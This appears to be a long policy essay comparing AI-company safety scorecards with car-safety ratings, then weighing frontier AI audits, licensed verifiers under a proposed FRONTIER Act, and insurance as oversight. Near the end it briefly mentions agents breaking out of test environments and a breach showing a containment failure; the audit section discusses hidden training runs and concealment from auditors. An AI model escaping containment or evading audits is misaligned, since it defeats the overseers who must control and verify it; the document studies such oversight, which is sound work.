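The institute sets no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain. One reviewer might base a governance grade mostly on a company's legal structure, and another mostly on how the company has treated whistleblowers. This lets reviewers discount a policy that looks better on paper than in practice. Meta's whistleblowing policy, for example, was reasonable as written, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how far the reviewers disagreed.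 They also can't rework a grade from the evidence, as they can with the IIHS demerits.

These are the results:

| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
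| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The written findings are often more useful than the letter grades because a developer that wants a better grade can act on them. The institute reported that no company had run a controlled experiment on whether its flagship model makes people better at causing serious harm, and that almost none had an independent expert check its safety evaluations.

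### Averages and cut-offs

The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain scores:

Overall score = (sum of the six domain scores) / 6

An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a B- 2.7, a C+ 2.3, a C 2.0, a D+ 1.3 and an F 0. Anthropic's six letter grades convert to 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55. Its published score is 2.66, apparently because the institute averages the exact domain scores and rounds down only when it assigns letters.

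Since a B- starts at 2.70, Anthropic missed it by 0.04. An extra 0.24 points in any one domain would have been enough. If four reviewers graded a domain, one of them could have added that much by changing a C to a B. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. Google DeepMind also got a C, despite scoring 0.27 less than OpenAI and only just avoiding a C-. Similarly, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist 2.0 missed a marginal IIHS rating by one demerit.

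Rounding down affects the headlines too. If the institute rounded to the nearest letter grade instead, Anthropic would have a B-, OpenAI a C+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D. xAI and DeepSeek would move up to a D-, leaving Mistral as the only company with an F. The index's text gives OpenAI a C+ in one place, but its table shows a C. The institute also publishes scores to two decimal places, and readers should probably rely more on those than on the letters.

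The indicators have no fixed weights, but the domains are weighted equally in a simple average, so information sharing counts as much as existential safety. A company with an F in existential safety and an A in the other five domains would score 3.33, a B+.

### What a veto would do

In the IIHS demerit table, a poor grade for safety features makes a system's overall grade poor, regardless of its other grades. The AI Safety Index has no such rule. The table below shows how two versions of the rule would change the 2026 grades. Under the milder version, a company with an F in any domain gets an F overall. Under the harsher one, a company's overall grade is its lowest domain grade.

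| Company | Published grade | Any F fails the company | Lowest domain decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | F | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | F |
| xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral | F | F | F |

The milder veto would leave the three leaders where they are, since a D is not a failing grade. It would fail Meta, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, raising the number of failures from three to six. The harsher veto would also remove most of the leaders' advantage. If the institute counted anything below a C- as a failure, all nine companies would fail.

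The argument for a veto is that some failures are too serious to offset. The reviewers found that even the three leaders had no explicit strategy for existential safety. If they are right, it's hard to see why publishing the instructions given to a chatbot should make up for that.

But a veto works better for cars than it would here. IIHS applies its veto to simple features that several carmakers already got right in the first round, whereas no AI company has done better than a D+ in existential safety. Even a developer that matched the top company's score in every domain would get no more than about 2.73, which is barely a B-. The existential-safety grade also depends on a few experts' opinions of plans for AI that doesn't exist yet. A veto would let those opinions decide the overall grade.

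A cap might be a better rule. The institute could, for instance, limit any company with a D+ or worse in existential safety to a C+ or lower overall. This wouldn't change any of the 2026 grades, but it would prevent a company from reaching a B+ by improving everything else.

### Scoring the safety frameworks line by line

Another way to grade disclosure is to score one kind of document in detail. SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, did this with the safety frameworks that 12 companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores each framework on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company has stated the maximum risk it will accept, such as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage.

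Each criterion gets one of seven scores, from 0 percent if the framework doesn't mention the subject to 100 percent if it covers it as well as possible. Firm commitments such as "we will" score higher than loose ones such as "we may consider". The criteria have fixed weights and fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them and governing the process. Unlike the AI Safety Index, which offers nothing comparable, these ratings include a published reason and supporting quotations for all 780 scores, so a company that dislikes its result can find the exact passage in dispute.

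The scores were low, with a median of 18 percent. Anthropic led with 34, followed by OpenAI with 33, the Emirati company G42 with 24, Meta with 21 and Google DeepMind with 20. Cohere came last with 8. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which is a reason to read the published justifications, though it doesn't make G42's third place wrong.

A framework that combined the best existing answer to every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. Companies could improve a lot by copying each other, particularly on governance, where the combined framework would score 75 percent against a median of 20. Seven of the 12 frameworks, for example, scored zero for internal audits. But on some criteria, companies had no example to copy. For instance, no company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

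A high score wouldn't necessarily mean a good framework, because Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process would work. A company could get credit for setting a threshold at which it must add safeguards, even if the threshold was so high that a dangerous model would never reach it.

### Grading openness itself

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has a narrower scope and measures how much companies disclose about their main models. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model and its release; and 36 cover how people use it and what the company does about misuse. In October 2026, *What Carries Forward* applied 24 of the 100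 indicators to 41 sets of model documents.

IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history. xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, each scored 14. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall may be because this edition was the first to revise the original indicators. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

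This index has the best evidence that grading can get companies to disclose more. For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked companies to report on their own practices. Fourteen did, disclosing new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The lower scores in 2025 suggest the effect may not last. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the ranking, and Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid the bottom but see little reward for reaching the top.

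The scores also reflect how much effort a company puts into the index. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies wrote their own reports and the researchers compiled the other six. The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all wrote their own, while the researchers compiled the reports for the bottom three, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI. But effort is not the only factor, since Anthropic also did not submit a report, yet it satisfied nearly every indicator that OpenAI did, plus some that OpenAI did not.

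A high score is not evidence that a company's practices are good. One indicator requires the developer to disclose a whistleblower protection policy, but a weak policy would satisfy it. In principle, a reckless developer that described everything it did could score 100. This limits what a worried buyer can learn from the index, but it also makes the scores easier to defend, because they are meant to measure only disclosure.

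### Why raters disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind

In SaferAI's study, Meta and Google DeepMind scored almost the same, at 21 and 20 percent. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, also gave Google DeepMind 20 percent but gave Meta only 5.

Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each rater set out to measure. They read only the frameworks, while other raters also count safety research and the reports that companies publish with their models. Meta's framework describes specific ways an attacker might misuse a model and says more about monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind's is vaguer, saying for instance that its safety measures "may be updated if deemed necessary".

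The AI Safety Index grades frameworks separately from everything else, so we can use it to check this explanation. If the explanation is right, Meta should come closest to Google DeepMind on frameworks, and it does. When the letter grades are converted to points, Google DeepMind leads Meta by 0.3 on frameworks and by an average of about 1.0 in the other five domains. Different aims probably explain most of the gap between the two scorecards.

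They don't explain all of it. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's framework indicators and drew on its evidence, yet its reviewers still put Google DeepMind slightly ahead of Meta. Both companies revised their frameworks in 2026, so the reviewers may have read different versions, and could also choose their own weights. The two companies were effectively tied in SaferAI's study, where Meta's one-point lead also depended on the weights. Google DeepMind did better on treating risks, 27 percent to 20, and would have finished ahead if that group of indicators had counted for 35 percent of the total instead of 25.

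Raters also disagree about how good the best framework is. SaferAI and the institute's reviewers both rated Anthropic's highest, but SaferAI gave it 34 percent and the reviewers gave it a B-. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version that SaferAI had scored, which may account for some of the difference. The rest probably comes from the standard, because SaferAI compares a young industry with ones that have managed deadly risks for decades, and describes its criteria as aspirational.

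In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, the post that introduced the current AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman wrote of not feeling great about the scores and seeing the site mostly as a collection of information, but still considered the numbers much better than nothing. A reader asked what a score of 100, 50 or 37 percent would mean, which is a fair question for every rating in this section. SaferAI's scores suit a buyer who wants to know what a developer has promised, and the AI Safety Index suits one who wants a view of the whole company. Averaging the two would not tell either buyer what they want to know.

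### Can a rater believe what companies publish?

The main objection to disclosure-based ratings is that companies write the evidence. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it can't verify individual claims, so it has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also finds it hard to tell poor disclosure from poor practice. For example, it doesn't grade how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose enough.

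Grades based on companies' own accounts can be too high or too low. A careful company that publishes little gets a grade that is too low. This may have happened to the Chinese companies, which have less reason to publish voluntary commitments because they work under binding national rules. The institute gives its reviewers a summary of those rules to reduce the problem. But Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral all got an F for governance, and the reviewers had little evidence to work from. Some found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that there were also no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers.

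A company that promises more than it does gets too high a grade. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a system card, according to Stelling and colleagues. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) complained of a persistent industry-wide gap between published frameworks and practice.

Defenders of this view have a good answer about companies that publish too little. Stelling and colleagues say they chose practices that companies ought to document publicly, so a framework that omits them is inadequate whatever the company does internally. A company with good private practices can also correct its grade by publishing them. This would usually take little effort, though a full description of security measures could help a thief.

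Supporters of this view respond to the concern about companies that promise too much by arguing that outsiders can check a written promise. Outsiders could see that the missing Grok 4 system card was a broken commitment because xAI had put the commitment in writing. California law now adds some pressure by requiring large developers to publish frameworks and allowing fines of up to $1 million each time they violate their own. That is a small sum for the largest developers, and it is unclear what counts as a violation.

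Promises can also change after a rater has graded them. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of safety frameworks from seven developers. Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 75 percent weakened, removed or relocated the commitment, although the companies also added 173 new ones. Companies that published accounts of their revisions failed to clearly identify 64 percent of the important changes, or 30 percent if a vague mention of the general subject counts. Weakened commitments went unidentified more often than strengthened ones (70 percent versus 52 percent). Google DeepMind, for instance, removed the example of a twofold speedup from its threshold for AI that accelerates research, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

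AI models did much of the coding in Zhu's study, and no other person coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Regardless of the exact figures, Zhu recommends that raters state which version they scored and score again after each revision. This matters most for promises about what a company will do in an emergency, and several of the highest-graded companies have since weakened their pledges to pause development.

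The defenders' answer works best for promises that outsiders can check, such as publishing a system card. It is much weaker for a promise to monitor models used inside the company, which a company could break for years without outsiders knowing, unless an employee spoke up. Stelling and colleagues accept that, without independent audits, outsiders can't tell a company with strong private practices from one that doesn't keep its promises.

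## The view that raters need access inside the company, and the dispute over who pays them

Outsiders can't check many of the promises AI companies make, so some people who study AI oversight think product tests and published documents will never be enough. They want auditors to read internal records, interview staff and test models the public never sees. But they disagree about who should choose and pay the auditors, and both sides cite product testers that insurers founded.

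### What an auditor would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the proposal in the most detail. It calls for outside experts to use unpublished company information to check the safety and security claims of companies whose general-purpose AI is no more than a year behind the best. Its 48 authors include Dean Ball and Gabriel Weil, who have since come to represent opposite sides of the dispute over payment. Several others work for organizations that test or insure AI systems and would gain if audits became common.

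Their main argument is that a test can be accurate and still mislead people about the company. They describe four ways this can happen:

- A company runs many models at once, including research versions and internal tools with more permissions than the public product. The flagship chatbot may be well controlled while an internal tool isn't.
- The company may change the product after the test, for example by loosening a filter or giving the model a new tool.
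- Parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm inside an agent that carries out a long series of steps.
- The public service may be well protected while the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are easy to steal. A thief could run the model without any of the company's filters.

More trials would not reveal problems in an internal tool that the tester can't reach, or show that model weights are badly guarded. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company. Auditors would test several versions of its models, some with the safeguards switched off, and confirm that customers get the version the auditors tested. They would check records of how the company uses its computing hardware, because a gap could point to an undisclosed training run. They would also read release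 checklists and records of decisions, then ask staff whether the company follows its own procedures. This could show who has the power to stop a release, which the AI Safety Index could not always establish from documents.

Companies have good reasons to worry about letting outsiders see all this, since a leak could help a competitor or someone trying to break the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored laptops, much as advisers do when one company examines another before a merger. The company's board would get the full report, and the public would get a summary with the auditor's statement that it is fair.

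### How sure an audit can be

An audit can take a few weeks or years, so the proposal defines four levels of assurance. The costs in the table are the proposal's own rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can see | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model through the developer's service, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Undisclosed models, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
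| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internal workings, samples of training and testing logs, records of decisions, staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Everything about the models, and any system or decision the auditor asks about | Tampered monitoring or hardware, collusion among several parties |
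| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections by separate teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The level describes how sure the auditor is. A level 4 audit could conclude with near certainty that a company's safeguards are bad.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for every frontier developer and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They say METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, did one of the first level 1 audits when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. In January 2026 they thought level 2 would be practical by mid-year, and levels 3 and 4 might follow in 2027 if investment started soon. Staffing is one constraint, as they estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI.

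The first two levels can catch mistakes and carelessness but are unlikely to catch fraud. At level 1, the auditor takes most of what the company says on trust. A company could advertise itself as independently audited after three weeks of testing on one model, and most customers would probably assume that the auditor had looked at much more. Financial auditors have long had this problem, since the public tends to believe that an audit rules out fraud. People would be likely to make the same mistake about an AI audit grade published without its level.

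An auditor would also list the conditions that a conclusion depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and the conclusion would expire if the company changed them. IIHS, by contrast, still lists grades for Tesla software from 2023.

### Keeping auditors independent

The proposal borrows many of its rules on independence from financial auditing. Lead auditors would own no shares in the company they audit. People who moved between AI companies and audit firms would have to wait before working on an audit, and firms would disclose their financial ties. A separate body, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, would inspect the auditors' work and could take away their credentials. The United States set up that board after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron.

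Some of these rules will be hard to follow in such a small industry. In other fields, a client raises concern under independence rules once it provides 10 or 15 percent of an audit firm's annual fees. An auditor whose only clients were the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, all paying equal fees, would get 11 percent of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit for AI may have to be higher, or that audit firms could take on other kinds of work. Many people who know enough to do an audit also own shares in AI companies, so the proposal would let them help with audits if they disclosed their holdings, but not lead them.

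### Car raters also need the maker's help

Even car raters, who have the whole product in front of them, rely on its maker for some evidence. When a system works only on mapped roads, IIHS requires "manufacturer verification" for five tests. One is the long test in which the driver ignores every alert, two concern cruise control after a stop, and two are among the six safety-feature tests. The manufacturer's evidence can decide the grade, because a system that failed all five tests and did perfectly on everything else could get 95 demerits, nearly twice the 50 that make a system poor.

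IIHS doesn't give a reason for the rule, but an obvious one is that a system that depends on a map may not switch on at a test track, and the long test can end with the car stopping, which would be dangerous on a busy highway. The one-sentence rule doesn't specify what the manufacturer has to supply or whether IIHS repeats any of it.

Euro NCAP's arrangement for driver monitoring is clearer, because the laboratory spot-checks the manufacturer's dossier. Suppose a dossier contains 100 claims and five are false. If the laboratory checks ten at random, it has a 42 percent chance of finding at least one false claim. If it checks 30, the chance rises to 84 percent. Spot checks can therefore deter false claims at a fraction of the cost of full testing, provided that a manufacturer loses more by being caught than it gains from the false claims.

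A level 2 AI audit would work similarly, with the auditor repeating a sample of the company's own evaluations. But a spot check covers only the claims in the dossier, and an AI company could leave out an entire model more easily than a carmaker could hide a driver-monitoring camera from a laboratory that has the car. Brundage and colleagues see the risk of such omissions as one of the main obstacles to the higher levels of assurance, so they want records of computing power that auditors can check against the company's disclosures.

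### Licensed private verifiers

The argument for access leaves open who the auditors would be and why a company would let them in. One group of proposals would have governments license private verifiers, usually called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to do the audits.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in April 2023, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the idea. The government would set the goals of regulation, and licensed private regulators would compete to find the best way of meeting them.

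Ball (2025) proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A developer could choose to be overseen by a private body that checks whether it meets a high standard of care. In return, it would be protected from tort liability (lawsuits for damages) when customers misuse its models. Governments would authorize several of these bodies so that they could compete on cost and technical standards. Like Brundage and colleagues, Ball would have the bodies oversee companies instead of single models, because developers change their models almost every week.

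The case for private verifiers is that governments know less about AI than AI companies do and write rules too slowly. Private verifiers can also pay the salaries AI specialists expect.

Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, turned the idea into model legislation. A member of Fathom's staff wrote a June 2026 op-ed in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, that called independent verification a crash test of the products rather than an audit of whether a lab had kept its word. That description makes IVOs sound more like IIHS than they would be under the main federal bill.

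### What the laws would require

That bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which a bipartisan group of members introduced in July. It has two kinds of outside review:

- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must have an annual audit of whether it follows its own published safety framework. It chooses the auditor and may pay it, but neither may have a financial interest in the other.
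- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period must also retain a licensed IVO. The IVO assesses whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are good enough.

"Good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A chatbot that mishandled conversations with suicidal users would fall outside that definition if the deaths occurred in separate incidents, even if there were many over a year. An IVO would therefore not be required to run the product tests that most closely resemble car ratings.

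The IVO would have far more access than any current rater. It could see unredacted records at any time, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could temporarily restrict the model. A developer that broke the verification rules could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day. The June draft that preceded the bill provided for audits twice a year, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), whereas the bill requires ongoing assessment.

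In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) called the bill a meaningful step but argued that oversight would begin too late without truly independent verifiers and records made at the time of each decision.

OpenAI, one of the companies the bill would cover, endorsed it in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of its sponsors, had pushed for a committee to take it up that month and for new language on containing models, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. But in September LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed no action after the bill's referral to two House committees on July 23. None of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by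 September 17 either, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) describes the federal bill and the weaker versions that states have tried. The table also includes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of pledges that six companies signed in September 2026.

| Scheme | Who would verify | What a good result would bring | Status |
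|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | An IVO licensed by the Commerce Department | Compliance with federal law | In House committees at last report, September 2026 |
| California's SB 813 | A private body accredited by the state attorney general | A shield from tort liability | Failed in the 2026 session |
| Connecticut's pilot | Up to five IVOs approved by the consumer-protection department | Help in court, short of a full shield | Enacted in spring 2026 |
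| White House Accord | An external auditor hired by each company | Compliance with a voluntary pledge | Companies to hire auditors by December 31, 2026 |

Virginia has also told a state commission to study IVOs. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to audit for catastrophic risks, though a pilot like Connecticut's might still be allowed if participation is optional.

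The accord's auditors will probably start first. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the White House announced dates on December 3 for SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by December 31. By January 31, 2027, each must have minimum standards for its internal controls and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance.

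The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards have to exist. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, pointed out that the pledges remain voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. None of the commitments with deadlines covers what the auditors may see or whether they will publish anything. A company would meet the deadline whether its auditor did a level 3 investigation or a quick review of documents. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering making the accord binding.

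### Weil's objection

Under most of these schemes, the developer would choose and pay the verifier. A New York State Senate bill defines a third-party verifier as someone the developer has engaged. Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks this arrangement will make verifiers lenient.

The argument is that a verifier wants the developer to hire it again, and a developer that can choose among several verifiers will tend to pick one that passes it easily, so the strict ones lose business. Competition, which is supposed to improve the verifiers' work, then lowers their standards. Weil compares the verifiers to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that issued securities shopped for favorable ratings and the agencies were under pressure to provide them.

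A legal shield would make this worse. A developer that might have to pay damages has a reason to reduce risk in any way that is worth the cost, but if a shield were available, it would have a reason to do only what is needed to qualify for it.

Supporters of IVOs have two replies. The first, from the Foundation for American Innovation, where Ball is also a fellow, is that each IVO would build a reputation, and no developer would want one known for being slow or incompetent, or one that charged more. This is a weak answer to Weil, because a developer may well avoid a slow or expensive verifier and still choose a lenient one.

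The second reply, that the government can take away a lenient verifier's license, is stronger. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry before it got a license, and would have to report its funding sources. It would lose the license if a model it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer then failed to make. The Government Accountability Office would report to Congress every year on whether IVOs were still independent. An IVO would therefore arguably have more to lose from a bad assessment than the rating agencies did.

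Weil answers that the government would need a lot of expertise to tell a lenient verifier from a careful one, and that a government with this expertise would have much less reason to use private verifiers. This is a real problem, but Weil probably overstates it, because checking a sample of someone else's audits takes far fewer people than doing every audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor repeat some of the work with the same access, which would expose a lenient verifier without requiring a large government staff. A verifier that does competent work but always gives the developer the benefit of the doubt would be harder to catch, since a second auditor might find each of its judgments defensible.

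It would also help if developers didn't choose the auditors they pay for. A developer could pay into a fund that a regulator uses to hire an auditor. Brundage and colleagues list such a fund among the alternatives, along with payment by insurers, large customers or an industry levy. They agree with Weil that a fixed fee isn't enough to protect an auditor who hopes for more work, and they would require someone other than the developer to pay for a level 3 audit. But they don't recommend a particular payment system, because there is little evidence on which works best.

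### Insurance instead of hired auditors

Weil wants to require AI developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would do the IVO's job with the same kinds of specialists, and could refuse to renew the policy until the developer fixed a problem. It would have to pay the claims if it underestimated the risk, and would lose the developer to another insurer if it charged too much. The government would set the minimum coverage and make sure insurers could pay claims, neither of which requires it to judge whether a model is safe.

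Both sides cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose mark appears on billions of products. Manufacturers pay UL to test their goods, and people still trust the results, so supporters of IVOs see it as proof that the arrangement can work. Weil points out that UL began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned, and that it earned its authority while it answered to them, before manufacturers began paying.

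Weil also offers an explanation for why UL still works. The people who buy a toaster are usually the people it might burn, so they want a serious test and manufacturers have to provide one. Much of the harm from advanced AI would fall on people who never bought it, such as the victims of a cyberattack. Weil doesn't discuss harms to users, such as dangerous medical advice from a chatbot, but by the same reasoning, tests that developers pay for might work reasonably well for these, at least where the user is also the customer and can recognize a good test mark.

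### What the history of IIHS supports

Weil's other example is IIHS, which rates cars. Nearly every US state requires car owners to have liability insurance, and the insurers who pay when cars crash also fund IIHS. Weil concludes that IIHS continues to rate cars honestly because its funders need accurate ratings.

The history of IIHS partly fits Frazier's account, in which insurers founded it to do crash research on a larger scale. According to IIHS's *Who we are*, three insurance associations representing 80 percent of the US car insurance market founded it in 1959, but for its first ten years it mainly funded other highway safety organizations. It became an independent research organization around 1969 under William Haddon, a physician who had been the first federal highway safety chief. Three years later, insurers set up the affiliated Highway Loss Data Institute, which publishes insurance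 losses for each make and model. IIHS opened its own crash-test center in 1992 and issued its first crash-test ratings in 1995.

IIHS could clearly be hard on carmakers because insurers funded it. It rated about half of the vehicles in its first crash tests marginal or poor, and in 2024 it rated the safeguards of 11 of 14 systems poor. A rater that depended on carmakers for fees would have found it harder to publish either result. The insurers also gave it claims data, which no AI rater has. That data now comes from companies with more than 85 percent of the market. When electronic stability control arrived, the data showed 15 to 17 percent lower collision losses for cars that had it.

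The insurers that fund IIHS sell car insurance to drivers, so they don't lose a customer when IIHS gives a carmaker a poor grade. But under Weil's plan, the insurer would sell its policy to the developer it was assessing. It would have a better reason than a hired auditor to be accurate, because it would pay for its mistakes. However, it would still have a reason to please the client, particularly if serious claims were rare and it could collect premiums for years before finding out it had charged too little.

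IIHS also doesn't sell insurance or pay claims. Much of the insurance industry shares its costs, and no single insurer's profits depend on whether one rating is right. This seems to support a shared institute more than having each insurer assess its own client. The closest equivalent for AI would be a testing body funded jointly by companies that insure the businesses using AI. Those insurers would pay for some of the harm, and the developers with bad grades would not be their clients.

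Having money at stake did not by itself produce a rating. IIHS released its first crash-test ratings 36 years after it was founded, even though insurers had been paying for crashes the whole time. Weil accepts a version of this argument, writing that bearing the risk is necessary but not sufficient for good verification, and that insurers need rules requiring enough coverage and enough capital.

Insurers' interests also shape what raters study. Insurers pay to repair cars as well as to treat injured people, and IIHS, which they fund, was running bumper tests by the early 1970s. An AI rater funded by insurers would probably study the harms that lead to claims. It would have less reason to study manipulation or emotional dependence, where a victim might never sue.

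### Pricing a disaster nobody can pay for

Weil argues, against skeptics, that insurers could price AI risk without a history of losses. They covered satellite launches before there was a record of satellite losses, and they priced coverage for nuclear reactors that had never melted down. They charged more where they were unsure. If they did the same for AI, a developer could lower its premium by making its systems easier to evaluate. Insurers already cover some smaller AI losses, such as those from chatbot errors. Weil proposes year-long policies that cover the whole company, with a new assessment after a major change such as a large training run. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that AI changes too fast.

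Tail risk, the risk of a very unlikely but extremely large loss, is a much bigger problem, and Weil concedes that insurance can't solve it. Weil puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Suppose an AI company had a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster of that size, and its insurer could pay at most $10 billion before going bankrupt:

- Expected harm = $16 trillion / 10,000 = $1.6 billion a year
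- Insurer's expected loss = $10 billion / 10,000 = $1 million a year

Even if the insurer estimated the probability perfectly, it would have reason to charge only about $1 million for a danger that costs society $1.6 billion. Weil acknowledges that in this part of the market, an insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor.

Weil suggests several ways to fill the gap. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones. The government would keep monitoring the risks that premiums don't cover. Frontier developers could share the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them caused, as US nuclear operators do under a 1957 law, which would give each company a reason to care about its competitors' safety precautions. The government could also cover losses above a certain size, as it does for terrorism. After a near miss, courts could award punitive damages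 based on the disaster that almost happened.

These additions weaken one of the plan's main attractions. Weil objects to IVOs partly because the government would need experts to supervise them. But a government that watches for extreme risks, or decides whether an insurer's assessment of them was false, needs the same experts. For the disasters that worry people most, the two proposals depend on public oversight about equally.

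Finally, Weil argues that insurance would reduce extreme risks anyway, because many precautions prevent both small and large losses. Weil cites a July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and says it exposed weakened safeguards and a failure of containment, problems that could also lead to something far worse. The argument is fairly convincing for stolen models and for agents that break out of their test environments, since insurers could learn from smaller incidents. It is less convincing for a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, because there might be no smaller claims to learn from and the first large one could bankrupt the insurer.

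## The view that cars are the wrong model for AI

Weil and the supporters of IVOs disagree about who should pay AI's raters, but both assume that outside testers could do for AI roughly what they did for cars and toasters. Skeptics doubt this, pointing to differences between cars and AI models that could leave a grade out of date within weeks, or accurate about everything except the worst dangers. Many would rather give a government the power to stop a dangerous model than give buyers a grade for it.

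### Software that changes after the grade

The IIHS grades for Tesla, which describe software from before the December 2023 recall, are an example. When IIHS published the grades, it said that updates might lead it to adjust some ratings. Claims Journal's *Tesla, Rivals Get Low Marks for Automated-Driving Technology* (2024) reported that IIHS would test Tesla's updated version, but no new grade has followed. Tesla has updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, according to *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator. Only about 1 percent of the recalled cars can still be running software as old as the version IIHS graded.

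A grade given before an update can still be right after it, though. In its recall filing, quoted by NHTSA, Tesla conceded that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". In April 2024 the agency opened an inquiry into whether the recall update had fixed this. ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla's recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot* reported that part of the fix required the owner to opt in, and that a driver could easily reverse it. The next month, Fortune (2024) reported that Tesla had told the agency of 20 crashes since the update, and that investigators could find no difference between the driver warnings before and after it.

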